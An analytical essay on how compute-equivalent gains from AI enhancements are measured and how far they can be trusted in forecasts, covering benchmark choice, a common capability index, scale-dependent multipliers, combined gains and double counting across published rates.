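Averages also depend on which benchmarks researchers picked. Researchers have an incentive to report flattering tests. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers are also more likely to compare an enhancement with a larger model when the comparison favours the enhancement, and calculating a CEG requires such a comparison. They conclude that the highest CEGs may not carry over to other datasets.

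This can happen without dishonesty. Schick and colleagues openly say they selected tasks where they expected at least one tool to be useful. They developed Toolformer to address weaknesses, such as poor arithmetic and ignorance of the date, that they thought further scaling could at best partly fix. Researchers have good reason to work on problems that scaling doesn't solve, but those problems have a small b, and the researchers then look for techniques with a large d. Published CEGs are therefore likely to be high for both reasons, even if every experiment is sound.

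Both teams also reported results that did not favour their techniques. Schick and colleagues published the multilingual scores, on which Toolformer had no consistent advantage over plain GPT-J. If Lewkowycz and colleagues had reported only MATH, the survey's estimate of the multiplier for their fine-tuning would have been 1,700, and readers would not have known that it might be 5 on another mathematics benchmark.

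Forecasts usually concern tasks, such as running a research project, that nobody chose to suit a particular technique. Typical gains on such tasks would probably be smaller than those in the survey, though we can't tell from the published results how much smaller.

### Measuring gains on a common scale

The best reply is that multipliers should be measured on general capability instead of single benchmarks. Forecasters care about general capability, and they can estimate it from many benchmarks at once. On a scale of general capability, an enhancement would have one gain and pretraining would have one slope, so the formula would give one multiplier.

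Epoch AI publishes a measure of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (K − D))

K is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting finds the values of K, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together.

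This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. If some models took both an easy and a medium benchmark, and others took both the medium and a hard one, the overlaps connect all three benchmarks. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one older benchmark to zero and its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The fit doesn't use training compute or release dates. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same approach to continuously updated data and rescales the numbers for readability.

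There is decent evidence that a single capability number explains much of the variation in benchmark scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explain about 81% of the variation. Capability also correlates well with a separate measure, the length of task that models can complete, in human working time. The R² for that fit is 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks with enough data. Ho and colleagues also dropped benchmarks at random, 100 times over, and re-estimated how fast the best models improve. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

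They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to the benchmarks they report. Measured capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had reported than on benchmarks they had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Flattering tests may therefore be a less serious problem for whole models than for individual techniques.

The common scale solves the problems caused by the tests themselves. A benchmark on which every model scores close to zero no longer produces a multiplier in the millions, because the S-shaped curve accounts for scores rising slowly near zero. This correction reduced Minerva's CEG on MATH from about 1,400 to about 220. When one benchmark is too easy or too hard, the others also supply information.

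But the method assumes that capability is a single number, K, which for an enhancement is nearly the same as assuming the second premise. An enhancement that raises K must raise the expected score on every benchmark. A calculator that helps only with arithmetic doesn't fit this. The method would estimate a small increase in K, too small for the arithmetic benchmarks and too large for the others, and the rest of the effect would appear as errors in the predicted scores.

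For small gains, if the benchmarks' difficulties and curves are held fixed, the best-fitting increase in K is approximately an average of the increases that each benchmark would imply alone, weighted by s², where s is how fast that benchmark's score rises with K at the model's current level. Benchmarks that are far too easy or too hard for the model have almost no weight. The influence of the others depends on how steep their curves are and how many of them there are.

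Suppose that an enhancement is worth 0.5 units on coding and nothing elsewhere, and that the index contains ten equally steep benchmarks. If two of them test coding, the model's capability rises by 0.1. If five do, it rises by 0.25. To convert these figures to compute, one needs the slope of capability against training compute, which Ho and colleagues call k. If capability rises by k for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, then a gain of Δ has a multiplier of

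CEG = e^(Δ/k)

With their average k of 0.168, the enhancement has a CEG of 1.8 in the first index and 4.4 in the second. On coding alone it would be about 20. Splitting one of the first index's two coding benchmarks into two similar halves would raise the CEG from 1.8 to about 2.3 without changing the model or the questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, which arises because they use average benchmark scores instead of results on individual questions. They also say that their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

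The choice of benchmarks matters even for general-purpose models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on a version restricted to software engineering, while Astra set a record of 170 on a mathematics version. Forecasters of automated programming and of automated mathematics would therefore disagree about which model is ahead. The gaps are only a few points, so the overall index still gives a fair idea of both models' general level.

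It is less clear whether this agreement would extend to separate enhancements. Ho and colleagues reasonably left out most systems built for one benchmark, such as the many agent scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified, because these systems rarely have scores on several benchmarks and would distort the estimates. But these are the kind of narrow enhancements whose multipliers vary most. The evidence that one number works well comes mainly from comparing complete models, which differ in both pretraining and many aspects of post-training. It supports using the index for the combined effect of a developer's work over a year more than for the effect of a calculator or a scaffold.

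For a task that no bare model can do, the index can produce a compute equivalent where a single benchmark can't. If a scaffold raises a model's score on an agent benchmark from zero to 50%, the fitted curve maps that score to a capability level, and the formula converts that level to compute. The conversion assumes that whatever improves scores on other benchmarks would eventually improve this one too, so it doesn't show that a bare model with that much compute would succeed.

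The forecaster still has to choose the index's weights, but that choice is much more visible than the choice of a favourable benchmark behind a CEG. Ho and colleagues suggest that users can select benchmarks or give more weight to those that matter for their purpose. A forecast about AI research would use tasks that resemble research, chosen before anyone measures the enhancement. The resulting multiplier would be valid for that mixture of tasks. Someone forecasting the effect on office work would need a different mixture and would probably get a different number.

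Even with agreed weights, the CEG still depends on the slope k, which is in its exponent. Ho and colleagues could estimate k from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and got values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. An enhancement worth 0.5 units would have a CEG of about 12 if k is 0.20 and about 65 if k is 0.12. They lacked the data to test whether better methods change k, which would make the multiplier also depend on how much compute a model has.

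## Multipliers change with the size of the model

Researchers can measure an enhancement only on existing models, so a forecaster who applies the result to models with 10 or 100 times as much compute assumes that the multiplier stays constant. In pretraining, researchers have found one major improvement whose multiplier grows steeply with compute and several minor ones whose multipliers barely change. Some post-training techniques seem to become more valuable in larger models and at least one becomes worthless, but nobody has measured with any precision how their multipliers change with model size.

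### Parallel curves

A constant multiplier means the performance curves for enhanced and unenhanced models are the same horizontal distance apart at every scale. The distance grows if enhanced models improve faster with compute than unenhanced ones, and shrinks if they improve more slowly. In the second case, the enhancement makes models worse beyond the point where the curves cross.

Scaling laws show how fast the distance changes. Suppose that prediction error, or loss, falls as a power of training compute both with and without the enhancement:

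without: L = A × C^(−a)

with: L = B × C^(−b)

The exponents a and b describe how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. To find the CEG at compute C, set the loss of an unenhanced model with compute C′ equal to the loss of the enhanced model:

A × C′^(−a) = B × C^(−b)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives

CEG = C′/C = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

The multiplier is proportional to C^g, where g = b/a − 1, so it is constant only if the exponents a and b are equal. If b is 10% larger than a, then g is 0.1, and every tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by about 26%.

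Real loss curves flatten towards a floor, because some next words in a text are unpredictable for any model. The algebra still works if one subtracts the same floor from both curves. But if unenhanced models level off above the loss that enhanced models reach, no amount of compute lets them match it and the CEG is undefined.

A changing multiplier also alters the form of the sum. If the multiplier is k × C^g, then effective compute E satisfies

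log₁₀ E = (1 + g) × log₁₀ C + log₁₀ k

The enhancement no longer adds a fixed number of OOMs. With g at 0.5, each additional OOM of training compute adds 1.5 OOMs of effective compute. An observer might attribute the extra growth to a series of new techniques, when developers are only applying an old one to larger models.

### The Transformer and the LSTM

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured two curves that are clearly not parallel. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. They trained small models of both kinds (the Transformers had up to 29 million parameters) on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted a power law to the lowest loss each design reached at each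 level of compute.

After subtracting a floor of 1.9 from the loss, they found an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The ratio is about 1.39, so the Transformer's multiplier grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is compute. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (an appendix to the paper gives 7.9) and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. Epoch AI places these two gains at about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the multiplier roughly quadrupled as compute grew 30-fold.

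Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the training compute for 2025 on a trend line through notable models. The largest runs use far more. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, from 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain over the LSTM of 21,400 times, including smaller innovations, some of them estimated from other papers. Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 846, and a better balance between model size and data accounts for another factor of nearly 10. Everything else contributes a factor of between 2 and 3. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article that discusses these results, reports that the same innovations would have been worth only 155 times the compute if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

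The figure of 21,400 deserves little confidence. The Transformer experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷, so the estimate extends the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the slopes might change at larger scales. Even the multiplier of 26 relies on some extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the Transformer at that point, which is more than any LSTM received.

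The effect of small errors in the exponents also grows over such a distance. In a sensitivity analysis for the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues start from a total gain of 3,360 (the main text gives 6,930). They keep the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and change the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total then ranges from 485 to 35,860.

Researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers but have done little comparable work on LSTMs, so better tuning at every size could narrow the gap or change its slope. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing one setting, the fraction of the network randomly switched off during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. However, they also cite 2021 speech experiments by Droppo and Elibol, which likewise found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. The multiplier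 probably does grow with scale, but its estimated value at 10²³ FLOP could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

All of this evidence is about pretraining, so it applies to the algorithmic term in the three-part count. A prompt or a round of reinforcement learning changes a model differently, and as models get larger its multiplier could grow faster, stay constant or shrink.

### Other gains in pretraining

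The same experiments also provide the best evidence for a constant multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues took their modern Transformer and reversed four improvements made since 2017, including changes to how the model encodes word order and how it keeps its internal values in a stable range. The older version had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one. The gain from these improvements therefore grows as about C^0.045, or only 23% for a hundredfold increase in compute. They found a similarly steady gain from the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. A forecaster who adds gains like these as constants makes a small error, at least if the curves stay straight.

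Some gains shrink and then grow again as training compute increases. One example is the gain from changing the balance between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. Under the later Chinchilla scaling laws, model size and data should grow in proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute saved by following the Chinchilla rule instead. The saving is a factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost exactly 1 (no saving) at 10¹⁹, and about 7 at 10²³. A researcher who compared the two rules only at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would have wrongly concluded that the gain disappears at larger scales.

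Researchers also disagree about which gains are constant. Gundlach and colleagues use a fixed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. Forethought objects that later studies found larger gains that increase with compute. Those studies differ on the size of the gain, with one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Forethought also describes a gain that shrinks as compute increases. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that removing poor text from the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

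Testing a single model size cannot settle such questions. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, describes experiments on a version of GPT-2 reduced from 1.5 billion to about 165 million parameters. Three improvements together had a CEG of about 3.5, while multi-query attention, which saves memory, had a CEG of about 1 in training. Josephson's team classified the three improvements as "compute-independent" and both multi-query attention and the Transformer itself as "compute-dependent". He puts the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times or more at large scale.

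Josephson acknowledges that these classifications rest on both the experiments and earlier literature, since his team did not test several sizes. He calls a technique "compute-independent" if its benefits appear in small models and "continue or accelerate" in larger ones. The multiplier therefore need not be constant, and a gain that grew from 3 to 300 would qualify. Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention, one of the three improvements, saves time without reducing the number of operations, which means some of the 3.5 may not be a saving in FLOP. The experiments support the claim that some useful techniques work in small models, but they provide little evidence of how much those techniques would help large ones.

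### Post-training techniques in larger models

Davidson and colleagues report that larger models often benefit more from post-training enhancements. The improvement from chain-of-thought prompting usually increases with model size. Small models gain little from seeing a few solved examples in the prompt, whereas larger ones can learn a task from them. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

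Most of this evidence concerns test scores, and larger score improvements in larger models don't show that the multiplier grows, because a constant multiplier can produce them too. Suppose that ten times the compute triples the odds of a right answer, and that a technique is worth exactly ten times the compute at every scale. A small model that scores 1% without the technique will score about 3% with it. A model with 1,000 times the compute will score 21% without it and 45% with it. The technique adds 2 points to the small model and 24 to the large one, even though its multiplier is the same for both. On a test with few questions, an improvement from 1% to 3% might look like no improvement.

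The CEGs themselves are too rough to show a trend. On a set of questions about sport, chain-of-thought prompting improved both the 8-billion and the 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM more than making them roughly nine times larger did. Davidson and colleagues therefore give a CEG of 9 in both cases, which is compatible with a constant gain. For the retrieval system described earlier, the CEG on one collection of text was 8 for a model with 172 million parameters and 17 for one with 425 million. Each figure compares the size of the enhanced model with the size of an unenhanced one that it happened to beat. The unenhanced model had 1.5 billion parameters in the first case and 7.5 billion in the second, so the difference between the CEGs may come only from the sizes that the researchers chose to train.

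The case for growth is stronger in reinforcement learning because the mechanism is clear. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) includes experiments on two base models from the Qwen2 family. The 7-billion-parameter model produced the target text 3.5% of the time before reinforcement learning and, after a delay, learned to produce it much more reliably. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 0.3% and largely failed to learn. Even with partial credit for partly correct answers, it reached only 7%.

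Fine-tuning also had an effect. The researchers tested a variant of the larger model whose fine-tuning had suppressed the target text, and the text stayed suppressed throughout. The initial success rate seems to be what matters, and more pretraining usually raises it, but other training can raise or lower it. If so, the multiplier from reinforcement learning would be close to 1 for models below some threshold that varies by task, and would rise once a model begins to succeed occasionally.

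The rise may not continue indefinitely. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) examined mathematical reasoning in models of several sizes and fitted a formula for how quickly test loss falls during reinforcement learning. Larger models learned more from the same compute and from the same number of examples, but each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the fitted learning efficiency approached a limit. A forecaster who measured the growth on small models and extended it as a power law would therefore overestimate how much faster the largest models learn. The formula measures progress during reinforcement learning but does not convert it into equivalent pretraining, so it does not give a CEG.

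Epoch AI also cites Khatri et al. (2025), in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the curve of performance against reinforcement-learning compute. This suggests that a better algorithm can be worth more in a longer training run, which is a separate question from whether it is worth more in a larger base model.

Forethought concludes that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers probably becomes more valuable with scale, but describes the evidence as suggestive. No published work gives its CEG as a function of training compute. An experiment to measure this would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, data selection and often an intermediate stage of training, any of which could affect the result. Much of its value may also come from better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which researchers have no agreed way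 to measure.

At least one post-training gain clearly disappears at the frontier. Orca, a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's explanations, had a CEG of about 10. Davidson and colleagues note that this method cannot improve the largest models because it needs a better model as the teacher. A forecaster who applied that factor of 10 to the best model of 2027 would add an OOM for a technique that could not be used on it.

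### Two definitions of the gain

Davidson and colleagues define the CEG by the extra compute an unenhanced model would need to match an enhanced one, whereas Gundlach and colleagues use the compute an enhanced model saves. Both definitions are legitimate, but they give different numbers at the same compute unless the enhanced and unenhanced models' curves are parallel.

Suppose that an enhancement has a gain of m at compute C by the first definition, and that this gain grows as C^g. Let s be the factor by which the enhancement reduces the compute needed to match an unenhanced model with compute C. The enhanced model then has compute C/s, and by the first definition its gain is also s, since s times its compute is C. But a gain of m at compute C is only m × s^(−g) at compute C/s. Setting the two equal gives

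s = m × s^(−g), so s = m^(1/(1 + g))

If m is 10 and g is 0.5, then s is 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6. The enhanced model performs like an unenhanced one with ten times its compute, but a developer who wanted only the original performance could cut compute by a factor of just 4.6. If the gain instead shrinks as C^(−0.25), s is about 22, which is larger than m.

The same thing happens with the Transformer. An LSTM would need 26 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. But a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP using about a tenth of the compute. A paper could correctly report the Transformer's gain at that scale as either 26 or about 10.

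The difference is greatest when a small model learns from a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher BERT's capabilities while using about 3% of the compute. By the second definition, this is a gain of more than 30x. But a student trained this way cannot be expected to surpass its teacher, so at BERT's own compute the gain by the first definition is about 1x. The technique greatly reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not raise the highest capability available.

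Forecasts of what the best future models will be able to do need the first definition, which is harder to measure at the frontier because it requires an unenhanced model larger than any that exists. Researchers can measure the second by finding the smallest enhanced model that matches the best unenhanced one. If they use that figure in a forecast without converting it, they will underestimate gains that grow with compute and overestimate gains that shrink. The conversion requires g, which is usually unknown.

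### Carrying a measured gain forward

Suppose researchers measure a gain of 10 on today's models, using the first definition, and a forecaster applies it to a model with 100 times the training compute. If the gain grows as C^0.5, the larger model's true gain is 10 × 100^0.5 = 100. If it shrinks as C^(−0.25), the true gain is 10 × 100^(−0.25), or about 3. The forecaster adds 1 OOM in both cases, but the right amount is 2 OOMs in the first and 0.5 in the second.

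A forecast needs a constant multiplier to hold only between today's models and the ones in the forecast, and nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. The same algebra shows how short that range must be. If compute grows by a factor of R, a constant multiplier is wrong by a factor of R^g, or R^(−g) if g is negative. The table uses the growth in training compute that Aschenbrenner assumes, about 0.5 OOMs a year.

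| How the gain changes | Value of a gain of 10 after 100 times the compute | Growth in compute that makes a constant wrong by a factor of 2 | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| C^0.5 | 100 | 4 times | 1.2 years |
| C^0.39, as from LSTM to Transformer | 60 | 6 times | 1.6 years |
| C^0.045, as from older to modern Transformer | 12 | about 5 million times | 13 years |
| C^(−0.25) | 3 | 16 times | 2.4 years |

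A constant multiplier is accurate enough for any forecast people make if the gain is as steady as the improvements to the Transformer since 2017. But if the gain grows as quickly as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the constant stays accurate enough for about a year and a half. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs for four years and includes 2–3 OOMs of extra training compute, so with a gain growing that quickly, the constant would be wrong by a factor of roughly 6 to 15.

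The periods may be even shorter. If a technique works better because the base model is more capable, improvements in pretraining algorithms should affect its value as much as extra compute does. Aschenbrenner estimates that compute and algorithms together grow by about one OOM a year, so including algorithms would halve every period in the table.

Carrying a measured multiplier forward is still partly defensible for longer forecasts, because developers can change which techniques they use. They can drop data filtering when it no longer helps and keep reinforcement learning if it becomes more valuable, so the total gain from post-training should be less likely to fall steeply than the gain from a typical technique. But a forecaster who relies on this is predicting which techniques developers will find and keep, which is different from extrapolating a measurement.

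Measuring g would help more, though it takes better data than researchers have usually had. Suppose they estimate a CEG at two scales that differ tenfold in compute, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2. Each is then uncertain by 0.3 OOMs, so the estimate of g could be wrong by as much as 0.6 in either direction. A constant gain could appear to grow faster than C^0.5 or shrink faster than C^(−0.25). If the scales are 1,000 times apart, the possible error in g falls to 0.2, which would still change the projected gain by a factor of 2.5 when compute grows a hundredfold.

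## Different baselines, combined enhancements and double counting

A forecaster who multiplies several compute-equivalent gains assumes that they share a baseline and that their effects don't overlap. Published gains often have different baselines, and there is little evidence on whether their effects overlap. A forecast can also count the same gain twice, because many estimates of algorithmic progress already include some post-training.

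### What the comparison model had

Davidson and colleagues define the CEG relative to a family of models, because the curve that converts scores into compute differs between families. They found that chain-of-thought prompting had a CEG of about 9 on two sets of arithmetic problems and more than 67 on a letter-joining task with Google's PaLM models. The much smaller gains mentioned earlier, between 1.2 and 2 on seven datasets, came from a different family.

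Part of this difference comes from the largest PaLM's shortage of training data, noted earlier. All three sizes were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so training the largest took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues use a rule of thumb from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which puts the best number of tokens at about twice the square root of the FLOP. With that much compute, the best choice would be about 3.2 trillion tokens and 130 billion parameters. The largest PaLM therefore had about four times the recommended number of parameters and a quarter of the recommended data. If it was only as good as a model with the recommended balance and half the compute, the bound of 67 should be about 33.

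But undertraining may not explain the whole difference. Davidson and colleagues point out that the tasks also changed, since the seven datasets contain less mathematics and symbol manipulation, where the prompt helps most. Their results can't separate the effect of the baseline from that of the tasks.

A baseline also includes any techniques that the comparison model already has. One method in the survey lets a model write programming puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that a Python interpreter confirms. Davidson and colleagues estimate its gain at more than 22 relative to models with no fine-tuning for code. In a related experiment, a small model trained on a larger model's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% without the interpreter's check and to 38.2% with it. Checked fine-tuning adds 30.7 points to the original model's score, and the check accounts for 16.7 of them.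 Adding the gain from unchecked fine-tuning to the gain from checked fine-tuning, both measured from the original model, would count the first 14 points twice.

### InstructGPT and the factor of 3,900

One of the largest gains in the survey is the product of two smaller ones. It comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

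Ouyang and colleagues did this with models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and asked people which outputs they preferred. The results depend a lot on the baseline. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt only 71% of the time. In log-odds, the prompt alone closes about half the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT, if people's preferences are consistent across comparisons.

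All the GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute is proportional to their size. From the preference ratings, Davidson and colleagues concluded that a good prompt improved GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Supervised fine-tuning improved the prompted model more than a 30-fold increase did, and reinforcement learning improved the fine-tuned model more than a 130-fold increase did. They multiplied the last two factors to get 3,900. Including the prompt would have given more than 500,000. The factor of 30 is in doubt, because in a footnote to the same calculation they use 4 instead and get 520.

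The multiplication also requires something that nobody measured. Let C be the training compute of the smallest model. The result for reinforcement learning is that

P(C, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) ≥ P(130 × C, fine-tuning)

To reach 3,900, one also needs

P(130 × C, fine-tuning) ≥ P(30 × 130 × C, prompt only)

On the second line, the left-hand model is the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The right-hand model would be a GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times larger than any in the experiment. Going from 6 to 175 billion parameters is also a factor of about 30, so the gain from fine-tuning presumably comes from the 6-billion-parameter model. The product is valid only if that gain also holds at 175 billion parameters, or 130 times the compute of the smallest model.

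The same reasoning applies whenever researchers add technique R to a model that already has technique S:

joint gain at C = m_R(C) × m_S(m_R(C) × C)

Here m_R is the gain from R with S already in place, and m_S is the gain from S alone, so this product is exact even if the techniques overlap. But m_S has to be the gain at the larger amount of compute, so the problem of scale still applies. If fine-tuning gives a gain of 30 for the smallest model and that gain shrinks as C^(−0.25), the gain is about 9 at 130 times the compute, and the total is about 1,150.

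Davidson and colleagues call the preference rating overly optimistic because reinforcement learning optimised for it. Pretraining is also a weak comparison, since Ouyang and colleagues start by observing that making a model bigger doesn't in itself make it better at following instructions.

The gains on ordinary language benchmarks are mostly small. Davidson and colleagues found a CEG above 130 on three of these benchmarks (two tests of summarisation, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions), but little or no gain on many others. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the model worse at reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced these losses, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

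The TruthfulQA figure is hard to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues report that the smallest model trained with the mixed-in text did slightly worse on this test than plain GPT-3 of the same size. If it still beat the largest GPT-3, the smallest plain GPT-3 must have beaten the largest one too. By the survey's method, leaving the small model unchanged would then have a CEG above 130. The two comparisons may involve different variants of InstructGPT or different scoring. That would remove the contradiction, but it would also make the gain depend on the variant.

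### AlphaCode, one enhancement at a time

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) shows in more detail how enhancements build up. AlphaCode writes many programs for each competitive programming problem, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits up to ten of the rest. Li and colleagues added six enhancements to a 1-billion-parameter model, one after another. The table shows the share of problems solved after each addition, for three of the four numbers of programs per problem that they tried.

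| Enhancement added | 1,000 programs | 100,000 programs | 1 million programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| Extra training at predicting hidden words | 6.6% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| Tempering (adjusting how peaked the model's predictions are) | 7.7% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| Labels for each problem's topic and difficulty | 6.8% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| Labels for correct and incorrect solutions | 10.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
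| GOLD (a form of reinforcement learning from existing solutions) | 12.4% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| Clustering (grouping programs that behave alike and submitting one from each large group) | 12.2% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

With 1,000 programs, some steps add nearly 4 points and others add nothing or lower the score. This column alone can't show that a step's contribution depends on the steps before it, because Li and colleagues tested only one of 720 possible orders. Topic labels, for example, might be useless in any order. But generating more programs is also an enhancement, and comparing the columns shows how the other enhancements interact with it.

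Labels for correct and incorrect solutions add 3.8 points with 1,000 programs and 0.8 with a million. Clustering lowers the score by 0.2 points with 1,000 programs and raises it by 4.2 with a million. Clustering may need the larger sample because, on average, only about 0.6% of the model's programs pass the example tests. Out of 1,000 programs, that leaves about six, and AlphaCode may submit ten, so it can usually submit them all without clustering. Out of a million, about 6,000 remain, so it has to choose among them.

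Going from 1,000 programs to a million multiplies the odds of solving a problem by 3.4 for the model with no enhancements. With the first five enhancements in place, the factor is only 2.3, so they seem to overlap with the extra programs. Adding clustering raises it to 2.9, because clustering and extra programs make each other more effective. Multiplying separate gains would therefore overstate the combined effect of extra programs and the first five enhancements, and understate that of extra programs and clustering.

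The result for clustering may not generalize. With a 41-billion-parameter model on the same problems, Li and colleagues found that clustering added 4.1 points with 1,000 programs and 2.4 with a million, the opposite pattern. On a separate set of test problems, it added 0.8 points with 1,000 programs and 1.9 with 100,000. They give no confidence intervals for these comparisons, so the differences could be due to model size or chance.

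Davidson and colleagues estimate a CEG above 6 for the six enhancements together, and above 100 for generating 1,000 times as many programs once the enhancements are in place. They don't multiply the two estimates, which is sensible because a product of 600 would require the factor of 6, found by comparing models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters, to hold at 9 billion.

### When separate gains multiply

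Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gain from combining several enhancements for the same task is much lower than the product of their separate gains, because that product would quickly become extremely high. For example, ten techniques with gains of 5 each would multiply to nearly 10 million. The researchers say they lack the data to test this, because few studies report gains both separately and together. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browses the web, they estimate a gain of about 13 from browsing on one set of questions. They estimate a gain above 220 from browsing combined with choosing the best of several answers, but that estimate uses a different set of questions, TruthfulQA, so comparing the two doesn't show how the gains combine.

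The highest gains in the survey came from combinations of enhancements, including Minerva's fine-tuning with majority voting. This could suggest that gains accumulate well, but Davidson and colleagues doubt each estimate and place little confidence in the pattern.

One can work out what it would take for the product to be right. Suppose that a model's error rate falls as a power of training compute, C^(−a), and that an enhancement leaves a fraction r of the errors uncorrected. Its multiplier is then

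m = r^(−1/a)

If one enhancement leaves a fraction r₁ of the errors and another leaves a fraction r₂, their multipliers can be multiplied together only if using both leaves r₁ × r₂. This requires each enhancement to correct the same share of the errors the other misses as it does of all errors.

Suppose that ten times the compute halves the error rate, so an enhancement that also halves it has a CEG of 10. Two such enhancements acting independently leave 25% of the errors, for a combined CEG of 100. If they overlap slightly and leave 30%, the combined CEG is about 55, and if they leave 40%, it is 21. A modest overlap in the errors they correct can remove much of the joint gain. Techniques that correct different errors can have a combined CEG above the product of their individual CEGs, so returns need not diminish. Diminishing returns seem more likely when several techniques address the same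 weakness, as when prompts and fine-tuning both improve a model's ability to follow instructions.

### What published rates already include

Double counting can also happen between the rows of a forecast. The row for algorithms often comes from a published estimate of software progress, measured as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. These estimates differ in how much post-training they include.

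In 2024, Epoch AI published a rate of about 3 times a year, which covers pretraining only. It based the rate on how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted Wikipedia articles and other standard text. It explicitly excluded chain-of-thought prompting, better fine-tuning and search methods, so a forecaster can add a post-training term to this rate with little obvious overlap.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues, who developed the common scale for benchmarks, estimated a rate of about 6× a year. They compared models by their benchmark scores, which reflect both pretraining and whatever the developers did afterwards. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, explicitly includes post-training and gives a higher figure. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it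 tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels. That minimum fell by a median of 16× a year, or about 60× by a weighted mean.

If a forecaster multiplies the rate of 16 times a year by Anthropic's informal estimate of 3 times a year for post-training, software progress comes to 48 times a year, or 1.7 OOMs instead of 1.2. If the 16 already included all post-training gains, the total would be too high by a factor of 81 after four years. The error is probably smaller, because Epoch AI notes that the existing estimates don't fully capture post-training. Including a full post-training term would therefore count some gains twice, but omitting it would miss others.

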